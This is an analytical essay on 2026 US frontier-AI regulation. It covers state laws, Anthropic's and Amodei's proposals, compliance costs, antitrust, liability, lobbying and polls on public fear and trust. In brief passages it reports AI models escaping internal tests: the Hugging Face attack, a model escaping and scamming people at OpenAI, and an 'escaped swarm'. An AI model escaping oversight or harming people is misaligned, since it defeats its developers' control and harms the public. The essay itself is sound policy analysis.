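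Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strongest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The existing laws therefore require little of the leading companies beyond what they were already doing, and almost nothing of startups.

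### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic (2026) asked for much more in its June Advanced AI Framework. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the states' threshold, if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for the four dangers in Amodei's June essay, publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and protect their models from theft.

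Anthropic offered several ways to stop dangerous models. Under the most detailed one, a government agency could act only if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, used an unsuitable evaluator, denied the evaluator enough time or access, or deployed a model that its own risk assessment or the evaluator found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court first. A developer that avoided these violations and deployments could release a model without waiting for permission, so David Sacks's phrase "DMV for AI" does not fit this version.

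It fits Amodei's proposal of 30 November somewhat better. He wants mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before release. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, and the authorities could stop training, internal use or release.

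Amodei's last two principles would slow development directly. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait. Governments would also control the pace of the industry, either by capping the computing power companies use for research or by blocking models that reach a given capability without matching safeguards. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) reports that he prefers the second method because it rewards companies for improving safety instead of just slowing them down.

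| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Power to block a model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | None | No exemption |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | None in the final version | Much as in California |
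| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | California's duties, plus yearly audits and registration | None | No exemption |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Above 10^25 calculations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Tests for four dangers, risk reports, outside evaluation, security | Yes, with several options and limits | Same tests as closed models |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier | Risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, waiting periods | Yes, including training and internal use | Same tests, by his account in July |

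### Who would bear the cost

Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, which is trivial for Anthropic but a fifth of revenue for a company earning $100 million. Under the state laws, the smaller company would avoid nearly all of this cost because its revenue is far below the $500 million threshold.

The burden is greatest for a company that has just crossed the threshold. At $501 million in revenue, these expenses would equal 4 per cent of its revenue. If its profit before these expenses were a tenth of revenue, its revenue would have to reach almost $700 million before its profit returned to the level just below the threshold. Lawmakers could soften this by phasing in the duties or charging fees in proportion to revenue. But few firms in this position would find $20 million ruinous, because training a model above 10^26 calculations takes at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of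 computing power.

Anthropic's June framework would also cover a new competitor with no products on sale, if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. This is reasonable on safety grounds, because the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. The length of a review would matter far more to such a company than the $20 million fee, which would be at most 2 per cent of its research budget. If an investigation delayed its first product by three months, it would spend another $250 million before earning anything, while Anthropic could keep selling its existing models.

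Penalties that don't rise with revenue also favour large developers. A $3 million fine is trivial to a company with $60 billion in revenue, which might cynically choose to pay it if complying cost more. Anthropic's proposal would make penalties rise with global revenue, which would hurt Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company that wanted rules only to burden its rivals would have little reason to propose this.

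The effect of the 60-to-90-day wait depends on which models the rule covers. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, Anthropic and OpenAI would often have to wait while slower rivals caught up. If it applied to every model that was much better than its developer's previous one, challengers would also have to wait as they caught up, and the leaders could keep their advantage.

Thresholds also need revision as training gets cheaper and more companies can afford models above a fixed limit. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year. The law also calls for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would resemble the research commons that Andy Konwinski wants. That work depends on legislators providing the money, and researchers cannot use the cluster yet.

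### Models that nobody can recall

The state laws neither ban open-weight models nor exempt them. Under SB 53, letting others copy and modify a model counts as deploying it, so the developer has the same duties as one that sells access. The law requires companies to describe how they protect "unreleased" model weights, which doesn't cover weights that an open-weight developer has published.

Anthropic's framework is less carefully drafted here. It would require a security programme for model weights in general, but in proportion to the consequences of a theft, so the requirement would presumably be light for weights that are already public. It also lists the unauthorised, malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical incident. Read literally, this might oblige an open-weight developer to report malicious changes that other people make to its model on their own computers.

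The larger difficulty is judging a model's risk "as deployed", with its safeguards taken into account. Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, a regulator would have to judge it without them. The agency could also order Anthropic to restrict Claude after release, but an open-weight developer could not obey the same order. The same rules would therefore be harder on open models near the frontier, including those from companies as large as Meta.

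A regulator would be justified in blocking a model's open release if tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since being unable to recall it would add to the danger, but not if the regulator simply assumed the worst about every open model. A fairer law would specify which capabilities make open release unacceptable and leave models without them alone. Amodei's fifth principle needs the same clarification, because a standard that required every powerful model's weights to stay secret would in effect ban open release.

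### Agreements between competitors

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow their progress, customers would get less capable products than they would under competition, and those who sued successfully could claim three times their losses. A good motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. By November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising AI companies on how to reduce this legal risk, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

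Antitrust law lets companies lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. They also would not need a waiver to obey a statute that required each of them to slow down. They would need one mainly to coordinate privately before such a statute took effect. The White House hosted some of this coordination on 29 September, when six AI and chip companies signed a joint commitment. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes the commitment as voluntary and nonbinding. A president's approval does not by itself exempt companies from antitrust law.

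Critics call a pacing agreement a cartel because it would let the leading companies save money on research without fear of falling behind one another. The US government made a similar accusation in 1969, when it said America's largest car makers had agreed to delay equipment that reduced smog, under cover of a joint research programme. The companies settled. But a cartel usually helps competitors outside it, who can expand while its members hold back. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down by private agreement, Meta and China's developers could catch up. The agreement would shut out challengers only if the law imposed it on them, or if the members also agreed to deny them chips, data or access to models.

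Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver limited to certain safety conversations. The Defense Production Act is one example of how such a waiver could be supervised. It gives companies some protection from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings, which are fully transcribed, and the agreement expires after a fixed period. A waiver for AI would need similar conditions, and a ban on discussing prices, customers or how to treat competitors that stay out. An agreement to share descriptions of attacks on models would be easy to supervise, but a limit on progress would be much harder because the companies would have to tell one another what they were about to build.

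InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the public could be in danger if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments. That is a good argument for binding law, but it also weakens the case for the waiver, because a company could abandon a voluntary agreement in the same way.

### Approval and liability

A company that has passed a government test may argue in court that it should not have to pay for the harm its product causes. American courts have sometimes accepted this argument. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state-law suits over its safety. A year later it allowed such a suit over an approved drug, because Congress had written a clause overriding state law for devices but not for prescription drugs. Amodei compares AI with aircraft and drugs, and whether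 AI developers could use the same defense would depend heavily on the wording of his proposed law.

Anthropic's June framework states that compliance should give a company no immunity and no presumption in its favour. In November Amodei wrote that companies should remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, according to thezvi, who agrees. Erick Erickson complained in September that Amodei's pacing essay left out liability, but Anthropic had already addressed it in the June framework. Compliance would probably still help a defendant in practice, since a jury may take a passed safety test as a sign of reasonable care.

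The California and Illinois laws also preserve existing duties and remedies. Private citizens in Illinois cannot sue over a breach of SB 315 itself, but someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have done what Erickson feared. It would have protected the developer of a frontier model from liability for critical harms that the developer had not caused intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that included publishing a safety protocol. A company that was merely careless could therefore have avoided paying damages. The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 calculations or $100 million in computing to train, so makers of smaller models would not have had this protection. The bill would have favored large developers much more clearly than anything in SB 315.

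In 2025 Dean Ball made a serious case for limiting some liability in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*. He argued that the United States had shielded railways, electricity suppliers and internet companies from most claims over what their customers did, and that no AI developer could bear the risk of every use of its models. He would still hold a developer responsible for its own mistakes, and gave the example of a model that escaped during an internal test and began to scam people. Something close to this happened at OpenAI a year later.

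Liability cannot fully replace safety rules, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe that kills them all. The Common Dreams column therefore calls for licensing and independent tests before release, as well as liability afterwards. A small developer that cannot pay for even a moderate disaster has less to lose from a lawsuit than Anthropic does. This gives lawmakers a safety reason not to exempt every small company permanently, even though covering them would also help the large ones.

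### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI's requests have changed with the political climate. In 2022, before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the company told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents Time magazine published in June 2023. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate the dangers the bill addressed. In 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, and Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

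By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Trade groups objected that it would increase liability and harm open-source work. In June OpenAI proposed federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model, whereas the government could under Anthropic's plan. OpenAI's proposal gives the state less power than the licence it asked for in 2023, though the company may have learned from events since then.

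Anthropic changed its position too. In 2024 it asked California to remove powers from SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei says he had mixed feelings because nobody yet knew which tests would matter. He writes that, in Anthropic's experience, requirements of little value could take up 95 per cent of compliance work. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding rules. A critic could reply that Anthropic was a small company in 2024 and can now afford to comply. Both explanations fit the timing, so the change is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

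Anthropic has been fairly consistent on whether federal law should override state law, with one awkward exception. It opposed the moratorium on state laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, although Amodei said at the time that he preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reported that in June the company asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. The exception was Anthropic's draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law, as Nathan Calvin complained. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed.

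The Daily Herald reported that legislators amended SB 315 in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, an advocacy group called Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. They clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. They also postponed the law from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits, though the newspaper does not attribute those two changes to Anthropic. The amendments made the law less burdensome for large developers without making it more burdensome for small ones.

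Money from the AI industry has gone to both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a committee that supports it, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the June proposals. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that this super PAC pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". OpenAI says it is not responsible for the super PAC. But its president's funding of the group is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading companies are jointly promoting fear of AI to obtain regulation.

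### Weakening rules and seeking them

Birhane and colleagues accuse AI companies of capturing regulators mainly by weakening and evading the law. Drawing on earlier research and ten months of weekly meetings, they listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

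The researchers identified 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by evasion of the law. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum's articles but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters, which shows how much the selection of articles affected the results. Forty-nine articles included an argument justifying the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 per cent of all articles) or is red tape (15 per cent).

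These figures measure what journalists reported, and the researchers say the figures do not measure how much capture occurs. Assigning the categories also took considerable judgement. Two people read each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 they agreed on no mechanism until they discussed it. Many of the instances concern alleged breaches of copyright, privacy or antitrust law, which do not necessarily show that a company has captured the agency that enforces the law. The study is better evidence of the variety of the industry's tactics than of their success, and it ends before the fights over SB 53 and SB 315.

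Still, the most common arguments in the study count against the gatekeeping charge, since a company seeking a burdensome law would not usually complain about red tape. The accusations that developers seek burdensome rules and that they resist regulation can both be true if they concern different companies or different rules. Nvidia can oppose limits on open models while Anthropic asks for tests, and OpenAI could ask Washington for licences while arguing in Brussels that its model was not high-risk.

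Both can be true of one company and one law if the company weakens the parts that would constrain it and keeps the parts that burden its rivals. A weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws, protected approved developers from lawsuits and made every newcomer wait for a licence would fit that description. SB 315 fits only the first half. Anthropic obtained changes that suited it, but the law exempts companies below the revenue threshold from audits and fees. Anthropic's June proposal would be more worrying if Congress kept the power to block open models and dropped the penalties that rise with revenue.

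Some people who fear AI want stricter rules than Anthropic has asked for. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The companies closest to building it would lose the most under the ban. Amodei has not asked for such a ban, and he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

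## What the public and officials believe

A law as strict as the ban Sanders wants would need voters who believe AI is dangerous, but they would not have to trust the companies that warn of the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. By contrast, most Americans polled in autumn 2026 thought AI might threaten humanity. Large majorities wanted rules for it, but few trusted the people who run AI companies.

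### The Politico poll

Public First, a London research firm, ran a poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September. It questioned more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. The poll began the day after Amodei published his pacing essay and five days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so AI safety warnings were unusually prominent.

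In each country surveyed, between 55 and 65 per cent said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or nonexistent. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American figures, from 2,064 adults. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Sixty-one per cent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 72 per cent of those who voted for Kamala Harris gave one of these three answers. However, one person may use "moderate" for a chance of one in ten and another for one in a thousand.

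Public First also asked people to choose between pausing AI because it is already good enough and developing it further for significant benefits. More people chose a pause in every country surveyed, with support ranging from 45.1 per cent in Germany to 50.8 per cent in Britain. Digi24, a Romanian news site, reports that a majority wanted a pause, but that is true only of Britain.

The Politico poll did not offer the option of slowing down, which is what Amodei had proposed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered Americans four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Many of those who chose a pause in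 the Politico poll might therefore have accepted a slowdown instead.

The Politico poll, conducted by Public First, also asked whether staff at AI laboratories truly feared that AI would kill everyone or were saying so to market their products. Digi24 and Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, report that people in all six countries leaned towards thinking the staff were sincere, and that Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to call the warnings marketing. Neither account gives percentages, so the lean may have been slight.

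The question was also about staff rather than chief executives, and it was asked just after Coxon and Evan Hubinger had spoken out. People who believed those two might have been more suspicious of Amodei, whose company was about to sell shares. The question also presented sincerity and marketing as opposites, though a warning can be both sincere and useful as marketing.

### How wording changes the answer

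Other American polls asked about the same danger in different words. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from before the attack on Hugging Face. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, published in October.

| Poll | When in 2026 | Who answered | Answer | Share |
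|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | Published in October | Adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

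The last two polls differ by 40 points because people are much more willing to say they are somewhat concerned about a danger than to call the risk high. Public opinion can't have swung that far between them. Without the people who answered "moderate", the Politico figure falls to 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent in the ABC poll. About a third of Americans therefore seem to think the risk of extinction is high, and many more are uneasy about it.

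Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a column that dismisses the fear as baseless, compares Politico's 63 per cent with a December 2025 poll in which Americans split about equally between supporting data centres, opposing them and having no firm view. The columnist calls the difference "quite a sea change". But someone can welcome a data centre and still fear extinction, or oppose one without fearing extinction, so the two polls do not show that anyone changed their mind.

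Americans worry more about other harms than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. Developers warn of both, but most people have greater fears than the escaped swarm that Amodei described in September.

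### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

In a Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. The same people answered both questions, and the two figures add up to 147 per cent, so at least 47 per cent must hold both views. That means at least 64 per cent of those who worry about human survival also distrust the leaders of AI companies.

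Some may distrust the executives for building something dangerous. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent of 1,277 American adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The poll ended on 20 September and had a margin of error of 3 points. People with this worry are criticising the companies, but they presumably agree with them that AI can do serious harm.

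In the same poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. People supported the companies' proposal by about four to one, even though they doubted the companies' conduct. Many may have wanted a slowdown already, so the poll does not show that the companies persuaded them.

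The spring survey in Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is the clearest case of people judging a warning separately from the person who gives it. Between 23 March and 3 April, 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. One question quoted Elon Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and a greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked, "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" Many respondents took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Several remarked, unprompted, that he was warning about AI while building it. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited to the job than most people.

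The question was only about trust, so the finding about the warning depends on what people volunteered and how the firm's analysts sorted their answers. Musk is also an unusual case, because Americans had strong opinions of him long before he sold AI. Most respondents said little about the AI companies in general because they did not know enough to tell them apart. Apparently few of them had heard the detailed arguments over Anthropic's motives by the spring, although several praised the company for refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

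Worry has also grown in Britain among people who dislike the companies. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out after the September warnings. Two weeks later, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies.

### Was there trust to lose?

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) repeats a question from earlier years in the same words, so its results can show whether trust has fallen. The share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026, but was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. The question covers every business that uses AI, so the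 fall may have nothing to do with the few companies that issue the warnings.

In March 2026, 12 per cent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said businesses were doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, compared with 13 per cent in April 2025. Trust in companies' handling of AI was already low well before the warnings of September 2026, so those warnings cannot have destroyed much of it. They also did not greatly change how Americans see AI in general. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, but a change that small could be due to chance.

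Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, sees the Politico results as an ordinary technology panic. He told Politico that most people had heard frightening stories about AI's future but had not yet felt its benefits, and he expected their fear to ease as they did. In every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI, which is consistent with his claim that many have yet to benefit. But Gallup's results suggest that familiarity has not calmed people so far, though feeling knowledgeable about AI is not the same as having benefited from it. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70 per cent, and in the past year the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent. Young adults became more negative faster than any other age group.

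### Support for rules

Most people already wanted AI regulated before the 2026 warnings. In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, majorities in every country supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that support ranged from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. In scenarios about workplace AI, people were keenest on strict rules when the technology eliminated jobs without making employers any richer, and much less keen when it also created jobs. These differences between scenarios mattered more than whether someone was on the left or the right.

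In a 2025 Gallup survey cited by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Support was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans. A year later, 86 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The questions differ too much to establish that support rose, but the results show that AI developers were asking for something most voters already supported. The developers' earlier warnings, such as the 2023 statement on extinction, may have contributed to that support.

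*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults by Bryson Gillette, found that respondents preferred scientific bodies and regulators, rather than technology companies, to make decisions about advanced AI. The survey was done for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause. The institute campaigns for that outcome, but the result fits Quinnipiac's finding that few people trust the companies' leaders.

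People lose nothing by telling a pollster that humanity may die out, so survey answers are also cheap talk. Jain's poll shows that some of these beliefs matter little to voters. Although 27 per cent thought extinction likely, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. The September warnings may not have changed this much. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned the poll. He had been a top target of the AI industry in his failed campaign for Congress, so he had no reason to want AI to rank last.

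Opinion is even less firm in continental Europe. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) draws on a nine-country survey taken before the September warnings. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent of people gave a neutral answer or said they did not know when asked about AI's merits. Fifty per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35 per cent on the continent. Strict rules have broad support, but proposing them may not win a politician many votes.

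### Whether the speaker matters

None of this evidence shows how much the speaker's identity affects belief. Public First asked about laboratory staff and Quinnipiac asked about company leaders, so their results don't show whether the public would find a professor or an official more convincing. The warnings also coincided with the Hugging Face attack, arguments over data centres and fears about jobs, any of which could have made people more worried. Slingshot's respondents heard one warning from Musk and another from an unnamed AI executive, but the executive's warning was about a different danger, unemployment. Slingshot then asked how respondents felt about AI instead of whom they trusted.

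An experiment could separate these influences by giving randomly assigned groups the same warning from different speakers, such as a chief executive, an independent scientist, a government official or a former employee, and giving one group the warning with no name attached. The researchers would ask separately about the danger, the speaker's sincerity, trust in the companies and support for rules, because the speaker might affect one without affecting the others. They would need a large sample, because even with 500 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points and would often miss smaller ones.

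The older experiments on persuasion suggest that Coxon, who gave up a job to speak, would be more convincing than Amodei. But a scientist might not persuade everyone equally. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found in June that trust in scientists in the United States differed by party, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

Party may also explain who doubts the warnings. In the Politico poll, Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to call the warnings marketing, yet Gallup found that Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than Democrats or independents do. This is the opposite of what would be expected if people doubted the warnings mainly because they distrusted business. However, these are different polls, and trusting a business to use AI is not the same as believing a developer's predictions.

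The parties differ most over what to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 58 per cent of Harris's voters wanted a pause and 28 per cent wanted to continue, compared with 44 and 40 per cent of Trump's voters. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The smaller gap in the September poll does not show that Republicans stopped worrying after Trump called the danger a hoax, because the pollsters asked different questions and grouped people differently, by 2024 vote in one case and by party in the other.

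Political argument may also make people less willing to act on their fears about AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI makes it less able to mobilise people. If they are right, both Trump's ridicule and his opponents' replies could help keep AI near the bottom of voters' lists of priorities.

### How officials used the warnings

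Trump dismissed the danger as a "hoax", but he also rejected a slowdown because China might overtake the United States, a reason that would apply even if the warnings were sincere. His later conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea that the developers cannot be believed. The Pulse of NH reports that after meeting several technology leaders at the White House in late September, he announced that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. They would have nothing to police if they had invented the danger, and if it is real, Trump was relying on the promises of people whose warnings he had just dismissed.

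Trump was not simply following his voters, who leaned slightly towards a pause. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. The Townhall columnist credits Trump for going against public opinion, and quotes Edmund Burke, the 18th-century statesman, who held that a representative owes the public his judgement as well as his industry. Burke's principle is a good reason not to treat a poll as proof that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether Trump's judgement is correct. It would equally justify a politician who regulated AI against the public's wishes.

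Ursula von der Leyen and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, found the warnings more credible because they came from people close to the technology, whereas Sacks found them suspect for the same reason. In her annual address to the European Parliament in September, von der Leyen argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. She invited the leading AI laboratories to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts to control the pace of development. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that Guterres said the world could not ignore such concerns, especially when they came from people on the front line of AI development.

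Europe's economic interests may have made the developers easier to believe. The EU has almost no frontier developers apart from France's Mistral, so a slower race would do its companies little harm and might let them catch up. But the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to close the gap and was preparing to invest billions in computing power, which is harder to defend while calling for restraint. If Kayser-Bril is right about von der Leyen's part in the AI Act, her agreement with a warning is an unreliable guide to the rules she will support.

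Bernie Sanders accepts the danger but distrusts the people who warn of it. He introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in early September. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that he complained at a forum in Washington on 15 September that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI, and that their chief goal was even more wealth and power. Despite this distrust, he wants to restrict AI much more than Amodei does. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked the same day for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, which is closer to Amodei's proposal.

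The forum's other main speaker was Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in his first term. Party loyalty does not explain his view that AI needs federal action, which he shares with Sanders although the two agree on little else. They differ over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a pause with Xi Jinping, who was due to visit Washington the following week, and compared this to Ronald Reagan's arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Bannon accepted the comparison but wanted to start with sanctions that would deprive China of American chips, and to remove Chinese scientists from American research centres.

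Rivalry with China therefore affects which remedy American politicians choose more than whether they believe in the danger. Trump takes it as a reason to go faster, Bannon as a reason to hold China back, and Sanders as a reason to negotiate. Voters are less concerned about the race. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent thought the reverse. Trump's voters were more competitive, and almost half of them told Public First that the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Britain and Canada, 53 per cent would accept falling behind for safety, but neither country leads the race, so they would have less to give up.

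California has more to lose from an AI slowdown than almost anywhere, because so many AI companies are based there. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, nevertheless signed an order in September to speed up new oversight standards and have state agencies study whether the most advanced models need a compulsory off switch. He may have believed the warnings from Amodei and Altman, but he could have signed the order for political reasons alone. He is a likely presidential candidate for 2028, his party's voters are especially worried about AI, and California's voters have been losing confidence in the technology.

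## Whether disclosure and outside checks raise trust

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and few trust the people who run them. A company can respond by publishing the dangers it finds in its own models, admitting the interests that might bias its judgement, or letting an outsider verify its claims. People learn about the dangers a company publishes, but they have only its word that nothing is missing. When a company admits a conflict of interest, they know to be careful but not how careful to be. Outside verification helps only if they have better reason to trust the verifier than the company. Any of these steps could also make people trust a company more than it deserves, so a good test has to measure whether their beliefs become more accurate as well as more favourable.

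### When silence looks like bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that customers can sometimes learn the truth from companies that would prefer to hide it. Suppose five companies have tested their products for safety and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. They may keep their scores secret but can't lie about them. If all five stayed silent, customers would assume the average score, 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Customers can then work out that a silent company scored 3 or less, or 2 on average, so the company with 3 publishes too, and then the one with 2. Only the company with 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

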